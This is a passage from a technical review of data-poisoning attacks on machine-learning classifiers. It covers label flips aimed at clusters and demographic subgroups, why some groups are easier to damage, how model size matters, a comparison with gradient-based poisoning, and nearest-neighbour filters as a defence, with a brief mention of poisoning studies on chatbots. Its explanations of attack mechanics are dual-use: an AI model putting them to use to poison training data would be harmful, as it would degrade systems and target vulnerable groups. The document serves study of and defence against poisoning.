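| UTKFace, all layers trained | 38 | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 | 2.9 |
| Adult, small network | 45 | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 | 1.4 |
| IMDB, last layers trained | 171 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.1 | −0.3 |
| IMDB, all layers trained | 136 | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 | 0.5 |

Adult is a set of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its worst-hit group lost 66.7 points at $\alpha=2$. Jagielski and colleagues say this took 48 added records, but 48 is the average size of the group, so at that setting the attacker would have added about 96. The groups in IMDB, a set of film reviews to sort into positive and negative, were the hardest to damage. When only the last layers of the language model were trained, no tested group lost more than 5 points until the false reviews outnumbered the true ones two to one.

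The tests by Tavallali and colleagues left open whether a neural network follows the majority label in a cluster. In these results, it does so only loosely. At $\alpha=0.5$ the true labels outnumber the false ones two to one, so a classifier that gave each cluster its majority label would make no new errors, yet the large CIFAR-10 network lost 29 points of accuracy on the worst-hit groups. At $\alpha=2$ that classifier would mislabel every member of a group, but no group's accuracy fell to zero. The damage to a network seems to rise gradually with the share of false labels, without a sharp step at one half. This may be partly because the attacker's clusters did not match the distinctions the victim's network had learned.

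These figures probably overstate the damage an attacker could expect. Jagielski and colleagues select the worst-hit groups by their measured damage on the test set, but an attacker would have to choose a group before seeing those results. Some of the groups are also small. A group with 29 training faces would have about 25 in the UTKFace test set, where each mistake moves the error rate by four percentage points. Among 100 such groups, a few will look badly damaged partly by chance.

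The attacker also does worse without knowing what type of network the victim uses. When the clusters were built with one kind of image network and the victim used another, most groups lost about 15 or 16 points.

FeatureMatch was usually weaker than ClusterMatch, but it harmed groups that a person would recognise. At $\alpha=2$, accuracy for Black women with a high-school education in the Adult data fell from 91.4 to 76.7 per cent. On UTKFace, accuracy for Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60 fell from 100 to 60 per cent, compared with a drop of 15 points for white people aged 30 to 45. The face classifier received only pixels, with no record of age or race, so it must have learned enough about both to treat these people as a group.

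### Why groups of the same size differ

Even individual images differ in how easy they are to attack. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) tested 900 attacks on 100 pictures of planes, each trying to make a model assign one picture to one of the nine other classes. The average success rate was 79 per cent, but 59 per cent of the attacks succeeded every time and 17 per cent succeeded less than 40 per cent of the time.

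Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, studied whole groups to find out why some are easier to damage than others. They used linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions), so that they could see how the attack changed the boundary. Their attacker adds examples and can choose both their features and their labels. They scored each group by the smallest number of added examples that made the model misclassify at least half of the group, as a share of the clean training set, so a lower score means an easier target.

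The researchers generated 1,430 two-dimensional datasets with different amounts of overlap between the classes and different rates of accidental label errors. Where the classes overlapped heavily, nearly every group was easy to attack, because many examples sit close to the boundary and a slight shift in it puts them on the wrong side. In one such dataset of 2,000 examples, the hardest group illustrated took only 70 added examples, or 3.5 per cent. Where the classes were well separated, attacks needed more poison, and the amount varied much more between groups. In one well-separated dataset, the illustrated attacks needed from just over 5 per cent of the training set to just under 36 per cent.

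Within a dataset, group size did not predict the score, and neither did the normal model's accuracy on the group or its loss there (the loss is the penalty that training tries to minimise). One quantity did:

$$\text{gap}=\min_{h\,:\,\text{error on the group}\,\ge\,1/2} L(h)\;-\;L(h_{\text{clean}})$$

$L$ is the loss on the whole clean training set, and $h_{\text{clean}}$ is the normal model. The gap is how much higher the loss must be than the normal model's for a model to get at least half the group wrong. Rose and colleagues could not search every such model, so they estimated the gap from a set of candidates.

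To see why the gap matters, suppose 50 blue points and 50 red ones lie in two parallel columns, blue on the left and red on the right. Each column has five clusters of ten points, evenly spaced from top to bottom. A vertical line between the columns classifies every point correctly. The top and middle red clusters are the same size and equally far from this line.

A model can misclassify the top cluster by tilting its line to cut off the corner, which causes 10 errors. To misclassify the middle cluster with a straight line, it must also misclassify either the two red clusters above it or the two below, which causes 30 errors. These counts are the gaps for the two clusters when we count mistakes instead of loss.

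Suppose the attacker adds blue-labelled points inside the chosen cluster. The vertical line gets every added point wrong and the tilted line gets them right, so the tilted line becomes the better fit once the added points outnumber the gap. That takes 11 added points for the top cluster and 31 for the middle one. If the attacker flips existing labels instead, six flips are enough for the top cluster, as the majority rule predicts. Flips inside the middle cluster cannot make the model classify it as blue. Even if the attacker relabels all ten of its points, the vertical line makes 10 mistakes, while any line that puts the cluster on the blue side makes at least 20 because it misclassifies the correctly labelled neighbours.

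A more flexible model could fit a closed boundary around the middle cluster, and the neighbouring clusters would then not protect it. Flipping half a cluster's labels plus one is therefore enough only if the model can change its prediction for that cluster alone.

Rose and colleagues found the same pattern in the Adult data, where they attacked 2,736 groups that the normal model did not already get wrong. The pattern was harder to translate into ordinary descriptions of people. For example, two groups of female clerical workers differed only in recorded relationship status. They were similar in size and the normal model classified both perfectly, but the "Not in family" group scored 0.07 and the "Unmarried" group scored 0.02. On a training set of 15,682, those scores correspond to about 1,100 and 310 added records.

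The incomes of similar people may partly explain why some groups are easier to damage. Among some groups of similar size, low earners were easier to misclassify if more people with the same characteristics had high incomes, because the surrounding data already supported the attacker's label. But groups with similar proportions of high earners still varied widely in vulnerability. An attacker or defender can estimate these differences by training models, but not from a description of the groups.

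The scores also depend on how good the attack is. For one synthetic group, the attack needed 87 added examples when it aimed for a well-chosen faulty model and 647 when it aimed for a poorly chosen one. A group that looks resistant may therefore only have been tested with a weak attack.

### The effect of model size

If flexible models can isolate a group more easily, larger models should be more vulnerable. The UTKFace results in the table suggest that they are. Training all 134 million parameters of the network instead of about 8,000 in its last layer roughly tripled the average damage at $\alpha=1$, from 13.2 to 38.5 points. The CIFAR-10 comparison is harder to interpret because only the large network had prior training on another image collection.

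Gupta and colleagues tested the idea in 1,626 poisoning experiments, flipping existing labels in groups defined by annotations. They used the Adult data, internet comments classified as toxic or non-toxic (CivilComments), and celebrity photographs classified by gender (CelebA). At $\alpha=2$, where two-thirds of a group's labels are false, target damage was greater in the largest models than in the smallest by 89 per cent on Adult, 45 per cent on CivilComments and 22 per cent on CelebA. At $\alpha=1$, the differences were 82, 27 and 0 per cent.

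Larger models usually start with higher accuracy, so their accuracy can fall further, and this could produce the same pattern. But it doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the largest models often ended up less accurate than the smallest. On CivilComments at $\alpha=2$, the largest language model had lower final accuracy than the smallest on 21 of 32 groups, and on CelebA the largest image model had lower final accuracy than the smallest on six of eight.

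Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups. One such group had 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhists, in a training set of 269,037 comments. The smallest language model lost 2 points of accuracy on this group, while a larger one lost 82. For the largest groups, model size made almost no difference at $\alpha=2$, because the attacker had flipped enough labels to change the predictions of even an inflexible model.

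Almost every attack on the smallest groups did little damage. Their average target damage was about 4 points on CivilComments and 9 on CelebA. This is surprising, because two-thirds of the labels in these groups were false, and the cluster attack targets the smallest clusters first. The likely reason is that an annotated group need not form a cluster in the model's feature space. A few dozen comments that share a topic may lie far apart, each among correctly labelled comments on other topics, so the flips are scattered in feature space even though they are concentrated in one group. The result therefore does not show that small clusters are safe, but it suggests that an attacker who wants to harm a particular small minority may fail if the model has not learned to recognise it.

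Gupta and colleagues found that a group making up 3 per cent of the training set could lose up to 80 points on Adult, but only about 35 on CivilComments and 25 on CelebA. They offer a similar explanation, which is that the characteristics defining a group are columns in the Adult data, whereas the model has to infer them from the picture in CelebA.

*Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) gives some support to this idea. The researchers flipped between none and all of one sex's lung-cancer labels in data from chest scans. When the model used the original representation of the scans, from which it could tell the patient's sex, a measure of the difference in error rates between men and women rose close to its maximum of 1. After the researchers removed most of the information about sex, the measure never exceeded 0.046. We would expect this if an attack on a group works only when the model can distinguish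 that group. But the measure would also stay low if the model became equally bad for both sexes, so it does not show that removing the information protected anyone's diagnosis.

It is uncertain whether the size effect holds for much larger models. The largest image model that Gupta and colleagues tested had 45 million parameters, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on much larger ones. Studies of chatbots give mixed results, and they concern attacks that teach harmful or unwanted behaviour rather than attacks that cause errors on one group. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found that larger models were more susceptible on average, although the Gemma-2 family probably showed the reverse. *PoisonBench* (2024) found that vulnerability rose with size in the Qwen-2.5 family and fell in Yi-1.5.

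### How small groups hide the damage

A small group may be hard to damage, but when an attack on it does succeed, the overall accuracy barely moves. If the group makes up a share $b$ of the test data, then

$$\text{fall in overall accuracy}=b\,T+(1-b)\,C$$

With no collateral damage, the second term disappears. $T$ cannot exceed 1, so the fall cannot exceed $b$.

Collateral damage can break this limit. The worst-hit groups for the large CIFAR-10 network averaged about 0.7 per cent of the training data. If such a group made up the same share of the 10,000 test images, target damage of 61.6 points would mean about 45 extra errors inside the group, and collateral damage of 1.3 points would mean about 130 outside it. Most of the fall in overall accuracy would then come from outside the group. Some of the damage there may be ordinary variation between training runs. On IMDB, one poisoned model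 did slightly better than the clean one outside the group.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) applies the bound to a classifier that identifies vehicles by sound at road junctions in Melbourne. The dataset has about 9,600 recordings, of which 84 per cent are cars and 2.7 per cent (about 260) are trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, which he counts as 0.5 per cent of the data. He reports that the retrained model classified 95.7 per cent of test trucks as cars, averaged over three runs, and that overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent.

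The two results are hard to reconcile. If the clean model had recognised all the trucks, misclassifying 95.7 per cent of them would have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points, which is within the bound, but the reported change is zero. Either accuracy on other vehicles rose enough to offset this, or the clean model was already getting most of the trucks wrong. Dahme does not give the accuracy for each class before the attack. He does say that the clean model classified about 0 per cent of trucks as cars, so if it was getting most of them wrong, it must have mistaken them for something else, such as buses.

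His largest attack supports the same conclusion. It was meant to flip 192 truck labels, but the training set contained only about 182 trucks, so it must have flipped them all. A model that has seen no recordings labelled as trucks cannot learn to recognise them, yet overall accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. If accuracy on other vehicles did not change, the clean model had recognised fewer than half of the trucks. A model that labelled every recording "car" would have scored about 84 per cent, only three points below the clean one.

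The budget was also larger than it looks. The 48 flips changed the labels of 26 per cent of the trucks in the training set, and about 0.7 per cent of all training labels if the other classes were split in the same proportion. Although 26 per cent is well short of a majority, it could still make the model misclassify trucks that sound much like the thousands of correctly labelled cars, as in the Adult groups with many high earners nearby. The bound itself is sound when there is no collateral damage. But a model that rarely recognised trucks even without the flips would give a similar result, so the 95.7 per cent figure does not show how much the 48 flips achieved unless it is compared with a class-by-class baseline.

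Checking accuracy separately for each class, as Dahme recommends, should expose an attack on a whole class such as trucks. It is less useful against an attack on one group within a class, because the developer must know which group to check and have correctly labelled examples of it.

Some training methods try to help neglected groups without group annotations, and these can make the attack worse. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues tested one such method, Just Train Twice, in *Like Oil and Water* (2025). It trains a first model, treats the examples that model gets wrong as likely members of minority groups, and gives them extra weight in a second round of training. They used photographs of land birds and water birds and added mislabelled examples amounting to 2 per cent of the training set. The method gave extra weight to 94.6 per cent of the rarest real group, water birds on land, but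 also to 98.2 per cent of the poisoned images.

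## How do label flips aimed at clusters compare with gradient-based poisoning?

Tavallali and colleagues left gradient-based poisoning out of their tests because it does not suit every kind of classifier, so their tests do not show which attack does more harm where both apply. Other studies give a partial answer, but they differ in budget, victim model and what the attacker may change. In most of them, the gradient attacker alters images, which a label flipper cannot do, and the "label flips" used for comparison are mislabelled examples added to the training set.

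### How a gradient attack works

A gradient is a list of slopes, each measuring how fast a quantity changes as one number changes. Developers train a neural network by computing the gradient of the training loss with respect to the network's parameters, then adjusting the parameters to reduce that loss. A gradient-based attacker instead computes how the loss on correctly labelled validation examples would change if one training example changed slightly and the network were retrained. The attacker changes the example in the direction that raises this validation loss, then repeats the process.

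The validation loss $V$ depends on the poisoned data only through the trained parameters $\hat\theta$. If $\phi$ is whatever the attacker can adjust, such as the brightness of a pixel, then

$$\frac{dV}{d\phi}=\frac{\partial V}{\partial\hat\theta}\;\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\phi}$$

The first factor is easy to compute, but the second is hard because it describes how the outcome of a whole training run changes with the data. Attackers have two main ways to get it.

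Implicit differentiation uses the fact that training ends at a minimum of the training loss $T$, where the slope is zero. The slope must still be zero after a small change to the data and the retraining that follows, so the two effects cancel:

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\phi}+\frac{\partial^2 T}{\partial\phi\,\partial\theta}=0\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\phi}=-H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 T}{\partial\phi\,\partial\theta}$$

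$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves. The method requires the inverse of $H$ and a model trained to a minimum of the loss. For the network with 134 million parameters in the face-classification tests, $H$ would have about $1.8\times10^{16}$ entries. Some techniques avoid writing the matrix out, but the calculation is still slow.

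Unrolling treats training as one long formula that repeats the update $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\nabla T(\theta_t,\phi)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and differentiates through every step from the last to the first. Training doesn't have to reach a minimum, but all the intermediate parameters must be stored. At four bytes per parameter, the same network takes about half a gigabyte per step, so a thousand steps would fill more than 500 gigabytes.

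Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, avoid this storage by running training in reverse, recovering each earlier set of parameters from the one after it. Their method works on any algorithm that changes its parameters smoothly during training. This excludes decision trees, because a small change in the data either leaves a split where it was or replaces it.

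### Estimating the effect of one flip

The same reasoning gives a quick estimate of what a single flip does, without retraining. Suppose we give one training example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training loss. At the new minimum,

$$\nabla T(\theta)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta)=0$$

where $L(z,\theta)$ is the loss on that example and $T$ is the average loss over all $N$ of them. Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon=0$ gives $d\hat\theta/d\epsilon=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. This is the influence function, which Goldblum and colleagues describe as a way to approximate the attacker's two-level problem.

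A flip removes the example $(x,y)$, which is a weight change of $-1/N$, and adds $(x,\tilde y)$, a change of $+1/N$. Putting the two together and multiplying by the slope of the validation loss,

$$\Delta V\approx-\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla V^{\top}H^{-1}\big[\nabla L(x,\tilde y)-\nabla L(x,y)\big]$$

An attacker can compute $\nabla V^{\top}H^{-1}$ once and reuse it to score every possible flip.

The estimate is accurate for one flip but not for many. For example, a cluster of 60 examples might have 54 labelled 7 and 6 mislabelled 1. A very simple model gives the whole cluster one probability $p$ of being a 7, and training sets $p$ to 0.9. Its single parameter is $\theta=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\approx2.20$, and it predicts 7 while $\theta$ is positive. Here $H=p(1-p)=0.09$ and the bracket equals 1, so the formula predicts that one flip lowers $\theta$ by $1/(60\times0.09)\approx0.185$, close to the 0.173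 found by retraining. At 0.185 per flip, 12 flips would change the model's prediction, but it actually takes 25, because $H$ rises to 0.25 as $p$ falls towards one half and later flips therefore move $\theta$ less. An attacker can correct for this by recomputing the estimate after each flip, which takes more computation.

A second problem is that gradient-based attacks maximise loss instead of the number of errors. Suppose an attacker has 62 flips and two clusters, each containing 60 sevens and nothing else. Flipping 31 labels in each cluster makes the simple model misclassify all 120. But the usual loss on a cluster is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the true label, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. An attacker who maximises this loss would flip all 60 labels in one cluster and two in the other, causing only 60 errors. Capping the loss would help, but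 the attacker can't use the gradient of the error count, because the count stays flat for the first 30 flips in a cluster and jumps at the 31st, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. The cluster attack needs no gradient because it finds the jump by counting labels.

### Turning labels into fractions and back

A slope describes a small change, but a label cannot change by a small amount. Gradient attacks on labels therefore let each example carry both labels at once, with weight $1-q$ on the true one and $q$ on the false one:

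$$(1-q)\,L(x,y)+q\,L(x,\tilde y),\qquad 0\le q\le 1$$

The influence estimate above is the slope of the validation loss at $q=0$, extended in a straight line to $q=1$.

At the end, the attacker must turn the fractions back into whole flips. Suppose the best fractional solution spreads a budget of 100 flips evenly over 1,000 examples, giving each a weight of 0.1. Rounding to the nearest label then produces no flips, and because the weights are all equal, the attacker can't use them to choose which 100 labels to flip.

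*Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways round this. (The date is that of a late copy; the work predates the attacks on neural networks.) The first attack, alfa, looks for labels that a newly trained classifier would fit well and the original classifier would fit badly. It alternates between two steps. With the fractions fixed, it trains a support vector machine on a doubled dataset in which every example appears with both labels. With that classifier fixed, it chooses new fractions. The second step is simple because each example contributes a separate term. The best choice puts full weight on the examples with the largest gains until the budget runs out, which leaves few fractions to round.

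The second attack treats the labels as continuous numbers, adjusts them by gradient ascent, and converts them back to discrete labels along the way. Both attacks assume that the attacker knows the victim's data and model completely.

### From support vector machines to neural networks

Work on chosen flips began with support vector machines. Goldblum and colleagues credit Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) with showing that well-chosen flips could poison these classifiers even when the victim trained them to be robust. Xiao and others published the original version of alfa in 2012. That same year, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used implicit differentiation to alter the features of poisoned points. This method suited support vector machines because an algorithm can find the exact minimum of their training objective.

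Most later gradient attacks also changed features. Muñoz-González and colleagues explain this by arguing that a poisoner typically does not control the labels. Crowd workers and dishonest annotators do control the labels, so the two kinds of attack often come from different attackers.

Xiao and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that an adversary who flips a share $\eta$ of the labels can, in the worst case, force a test error of at least $2\eta$. The cluster attack's limit of two errors per flip therefore reflects a factor that is not specific to classifiers built from centroids. The reason is presumably the same as for the cluster attack. If half the labels in a region are false, a learning algorithm cannot determine from the labels alone which half is correct.

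### Tests on whole datasets

The broadest measured comparison comes from Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. They let each attacker add poisoned examples equal to 3 per cent of the training set, then retrained the victim model from scratch. Their own attack, TGDA (total gradient descent ascent), uses the implicit slope to train a second network that turns clean images into poisoned ones with their correct labels intact. They compared it with the back-gradient attack, MetaPoison (which unrolls a few training steps and averages over many models), and mislabelled images.

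The table gives the fall in test accuracy in percentage points, with the time taken to compute the attack in brackets.

| Data and victim | Label flips | Back-gradient | MetaPoison | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 1.52 | 2.53 (27 h) | not tested | 2.79 (1.1 h) |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 0.05 | 0.37 (239 h) | not tested | 1.50 (15 h) |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.01 | 0.09 (2,153 h) | not tested | 1.11 (75 h) |
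| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 0.45 | not tested | 1.13 (35 h) | 4.29 (42 h) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.16 | not tested | 2.05 (108 h) | 5.54 (162 h) |

(A few of the printed falls differ slightly from the accuracies beside them. MetaPoison's 1.13, for example, should be 1.30. The CIFAR-10 runs of TGDA used eight graphics processors in parallel.)

The label flips do less damage than gradient-based poisoning in every comparison in the table, and almost none against neural networks. But this was a weak version of the attack, because Lu and colleagues relabelled each digit $y$ as $10-y$ without choosing which images to relabel. As written, the rule leaves every 5 unchanged and gives every 0 the label 10, so it may be a misprint. Flips scattered like this leave about three false labels for every hundred true ones in each cluster, so true labels remain the majority in all of them. Logistic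 regression suffered more because it is a linear model, and false labels far from its boundary can still tilt it. The table is good evidence that gradient attacks beat scattered flips, but it doesn't test flips concentrated in a cluster.

They also added as many mislabelled images as there were training images and report that accuracy fell by only 0.1 points on the three-layer network and 0.07 on the convolutional one, which they take as further evidence that neural networks withstand massive label noise. This result is hard to believe. When a fixed rule chooses the false labels, they agree with one another, so nearly every kind of digit should have one false label for each true one, and a network trained on such data ought to be wrong about half the time. At the same ratio, the large CIFAR-10 network in the tests by Jagielski and colleagues lost an average of 61.6 points on its five worst-hit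 groups. The result deserves little weight until someone reproduces it.

To compare the gradient attacks with the cluster attack, we can divide the fall in accuracy by the budget, which gives the errors caused per added example on a test set as large as the training set. TGDA caused about 0.4 to 0.5 errors per added image on the two MNIST networks, 1.4 on the CIFAR-10 convolutional network and 1.8 on ResNet-18. Against a model that followed every cluster's majority, each concentrated flip would cause about two errors and each mislabelled addition about one.

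But neural networks follow the majority only loosely. In those worst-hit CIFAR-10 groups, adding one image per group member caused about 0.6 errors in the group per added image. Half as many flips would give the same ratio of false labels to true ones, which suggests about 1.2 errors per flip. That is below TGDA's figure for ResNet-18 and above its figures for MNIST. The networks differ, and these are the groups that turned out worst, so the comparison can't show which attack is stronger. Still, the gap between gradient attacks and well-aimed flips appears to be far smaller than it looks in the table.

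### Tests on the same groups

Jagielski and colleagues compared label flips with gradient-based poisoning more closely, using ten groups from the UTKFace photographs. They attacked each group with mislabelled images, then used those same images as the starting point for two gradient-based attacks that altered the pixels.

The more thorough attack uses influence functions. The other, called gradient optimisation, needs less computation because it replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix. In effect, it selects the pixels that would most harm the group if the victim took a single training step on the poisoned data.

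Using gradients made the attack much stronger when the victim trained only the last layer of its network. With one added image per group member, mislabelling alone raised the error on the group by 8.4 percentage points, gradient optimisation by 15.5 and influence functions by 38.6. Gradient optimisation took about 40 seconds and influence functions took 5.4 hours.

When the victim trained all 134 million parameters, the order reversed. Mislabelling images without altering them raised the error by 23.5 points, while gradient optimisation raised it by 18.2. With two added images per group member, the increases were 31.8 and 18.5 points. Influence functions were too slow to test on this network, as each attack would have taken more than a day.

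This is probably because training all the layers moves the network far from the point where the attacker computed the gradients. Jagielski and colleagues point to other work in which influence functions break down on deep models. Other gradient attacks may not fail this way. TGDA did well on ResNet-18, but it repeatedly updates the victim's network while preparing the poison, whereas gradient optimisation computes only one step ahead. So on large networks, plain mislabelling beats a gradient attack that uses little compute, but may still lose to one that uses more.

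Another practical advantage of label flips is that they work on any kind of data. Jagielski and colleagues used gradient-based attacks only on photographs, because a pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a word in a film review or a job title in a census record can't be changed slightly.

### Five practical differences

| | Flips aimed at clusters | Gradient-based poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | Data like the victim's, but not the model | Data like the victim's, and the model or a stand-in for it |
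| Computing cost | One small clustering model | From 40 seconds to 2,153 hours in the tests above |
| Models covered | Any, but most effective where a region takes its majority label | Models that train in smooth steps; trees only through a stand-in |
| Damage per changed example | At most about two errors per flip with fixed centroids; untested on neural networks | About 0.4 to 1.8 errors per added image for TGDA on neural networks |
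| Visibility | A wrong label on an unaltered example | Altered features, sometimes with correct labels |

Trees have no gradient, but this is less of an obstacle than Tavallali and colleagues imply, because an attacker can prepare the poison against a stand-in model that has gradients and hope that it also harms the tree. Muñoz-González and colleagues report that poisoned examples transfer between learning algorithms. Lu and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on the stand-in. Poison made against logistic regression lowered the three-layer network's accuracy by only 0.12 points, compared with 1.47 for poison made against the convolutional network and 1.50 for poison made against the three-layer network itself. Neither group tested this on trees.

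How easily the victim can spot the poison depends on what they check. Anyone who can judge an example can see that its label has been flipped. TGDA's poisoned images carry their correct labels, and those made against neural networks look much like ordinary images, so a second annotator would probably approve them. Those made against logistic regression were easy to tell from real ones. Removing the 3 per cent of training examples with the highest loss hardly weakened TGDA on the convolutional network, where the fall in accuracy went from 1.11 points to 1.10. Sever, a defence that removes examples whose gradients stand out from the rest, reduced the fall to 0.98 points.

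### Where each attack fails

A gradient attacker improves the poison in small steps and stops when no small change does more harm, even if a very different set of changes would do much more. Rose and colleagues cite this problem of poor local optima as a reason for not using gradient attacks in their study of vulnerable groups. The problem appears in the transfer tests, where the attack made for logistic regression missed a more harmful one. It lowered that model's accuracy by 2.79 points, while poison made against the convolutional network lowered it by 3.22 points.

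Rose and colleagues instead picked a faulty model in advance and searched for added points that would make training produce it. They created their faulty models by training on randomly flipped labels. An attacker can thus use label flips to find out which failures are possible, then use optimisation to cause them with fewer poisoned points. In the Adult census data, the first round of this search gave the smallest successful attack for all but three of the 2,736 groups.

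The cluster attack does not use gradient ascent, so it cannot get stuck in the same way, but it depends on clusters that match the victim's model. In the CIFAR-10 tests described earlier, building the clusters with a different network cut the damage to roughly a quarter. Gradient attacks lose even more with a bad stand-in, as the fall from 1.50 to 0.12 shows, so this weakness does not favour either attack. Both kinds of attacker can test the poison on a stand-in before using it, though a cluster attacker would need a training run to do so.

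Targeting a cluster also makes gradient-based poisoning more effective. Jagielski and colleagues took Witches' Brew, a gradient attack that alters training images so that the model misclassifies chosen test images, and changed only how it picked its 30 targets. With 500 poisoned images, the model misclassified 7.2 per cent of targets chosen at random from one class and 13.4 per cent of those chosen from one cluster. This suggests that similar inputs are easier to misclassify together, even when the attacker alters images instead of labels.

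An annotator, who can change only labels, could also combine the methods by clustering the data to choose a group and then using gradients to choose which labels to flip within it. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attack already uses gradients to guide the flips, but an annotator could not use it as it stands because the attack keeps changing the flips during training.

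## How do nearest-neighbour filters find flipped labels, and when do they fail?

A nearest-neighbour filter compares each training example with the examples closest to it in feature space, and removes or relabels the example if its label differs from most of theirs. The filter runs before training, so it works with any kind of model (other defences make a similar comparison during training). It catches nearly all flips scattered at random through well-separated classes. But once most labels in a cluster are false, the filter begins to replace correct labels with false ones.

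### Editing by majority vote

Nearest-neighbour filtering is older than data poisoning. Wilson (1972), in *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data*, wanted a better nearest-neighbour classifier for tasks such as reading handwriting and decoding hand-sent Morse. His rule, now called edited nearest neighbours, compares the label of every stored example with the most common label among its $k$ nearest neighbours, then deletes all the examples whose labels differ. A new input gets the label of the closest remaining example.

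Suppose that in some region a share $p$ of the examples have the label 7 and the rest have the label 1, with the two mixed at random. With $k=3$, the neighbours' majority is 7 with probability $V(p)=3p^2-2p^3$. A 7 survives only if its neighbours agree with it, and so does a 1, so the share of sevens after editing is

$$p'=\frac{p\,V(p)}{p\,V(p)+(1-p)\,V(1-p)}$$

If 900 of 1,000 examples are labelled 7 and the other 100 are labelled 1, the filter keeps about 875 of the 7s but only 3 of the 1s. The share of 1s falls from 10 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

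In Wilson's problem the classes overlap, so some correctly labelled ones look like sevens. Deleting them helps because a classifier that copies the closest label would otherwise copy too many exceptions. In one example with two overlapping bell curves, the edited rule with $k=3$ made only about 10 per cent more errors than the best possible rule. Wilson estimated that, where the best rule errs about once in 100 decisions, an observer would need about 100,000 decisions to tell the two rules apart reliably.

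His proof assumes a very large number of examples, each drawn independently. Accidental labelling errors may come close to meeting this assumption, but an attacker's flips do not, because the attacker chooses them together.

### Relabelling instead of deleting

Paudice and colleagues turned the idea into a defence against label flipping in 2018, alongside the greedy attack described earlier. Their filter, which they call label sanitisation, handles each training example as follows:

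1. Find its $k$ closest neighbours by ordinary straight-line distance.
2. Find the most common label among them, and the share of neighbours that have it.
3. If that share is at least a threshold $\eta$, between 0.5 and 1, give the example that label. Otherwise leave its label alone.

The defender can repeat the whole pass until no labels change.

Relabelling keeps the training set at full size, but a mistake is worse than a wrong deletion under Wilson's rule because it adds a false example as well as losing an honest one. Paudice and colleagues accept that some examples will be wrongly relabelled where two classes overlap. They expect these mistakes to affect both classes about equally, and so to do little harm to the classifier.

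They tested the filter against that attack in the same set-up, with three two-class datasets and 100 training examples, and averaged the results over ten random splits. Without the filter, flipping 20 per cent of the labels more than doubled the error on every dataset. With it, the error returned to about its clean level on the breast-cancer and spam data, and stayed very slightly above that level on the digits 1 and 7. When there was no attack, the filter made the classifier slightly worse, presumably because it changed some correct labels.

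On the breast-cancer data they also varied $k$ and the threshold $\eta$. A larger $k$ helped when many labels were false, and a smaller one did slightly better when few or none were. The threshold mattered more. A high $\eta$ weakened the defence because fewer examples met it, while a low $\eta$ held up better under attack but did slightly worse when there was no attack.

The main test set the threshold $\eta$ to 0.5. With two classes, the most common label always has at least half the votes, so every example meets the threshold and the filter gives each one the majority label of its neighbours.

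The results are encouraging, but they come from a small test that favoured the defender in two ways. First, the attacker chose flips by how much they damaged an undefended classifier and did not try to evade a filter. Such flips tend to lie far from the boundary, among correctly labelled examples of their true class, where a neighbour vote works best. Second, Paudice and colleagues chose $k$ using 100 validation examples that the attacker could not touch. This clean set was as large as the training set, so a defender who had it could have trained on it alone. The paper does not report how well that would have worked.

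### A test by another group

Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021), in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, ran the filter on seven small datasets with the same settings, $k=10$ and a threshold of 0.6. They deleted suspect examples instead of relabelling them. Poison from the back-gradient attack made up 10 per cent of each training set. This attack gives an example a false label and then moves its features, so the test was harder than one with flips alone.

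Müller and colleagues report that the filter had an average false positive rate of 3.1 per cent and an average false negative rate of 1.8 per cent. These appear to be shares of the whole training set, since random guessing gives 9 per cent for both. If so, the filter found about 82 per cent of the poisoned examples (its recall), and about 73 per cent of the examples it flagged were poisoned (its precision).

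Results on individual datasets varied widely around the averages. On two classes of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, the filter made no mistakes. On Spambase, the spam dataset, it found only about half the flipped labels, and two out of three examples it flagged were not poisoned. Paudice and colleagues had reported that the classifier recovered almost completely on the same data with twice the share of flipped labels. The attacks and measures differ, and a classifier can recover while many flipped labels remain. But the gap also suggests that the filter's performance depends heavily on tuning $k$ with clean data.

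Müller and colleagues blame the weaknesses of such filters on the "curse of dimensionality", which makes distances less informative as the number of features grows. Their own results don't fit this explanation well, since Spambase has 57 features and the clothing images have 784. What the features measure seems to matter more than their number, which is why some defenders compare examples in a learned feature space instead.

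Their own defence discards examples whose labels a trained model gives a low probability. It raised fewer false alarms than the neighbour filter, at 1.6 per cent, but missed slightly more poison, at 2.2 per cent. This contradicts their claim that it makes fewer mistakes of both kinds.

### Why a flipped majority defeats the vote

None of these tests put false labels in the majority anywhere on purpose. To see what happens then, suppose that a share $f$ of the labels in a cluster are false, all of them naming the same wrong class, and treat each neighbour's label as an independent draw. With $k=10$, the chance that six or more neighbours have the false label is

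$$P(f)=\sum_{j=6}^{10}\binom{10}{j}f^{\,j}(1-f)^{10-j}$$

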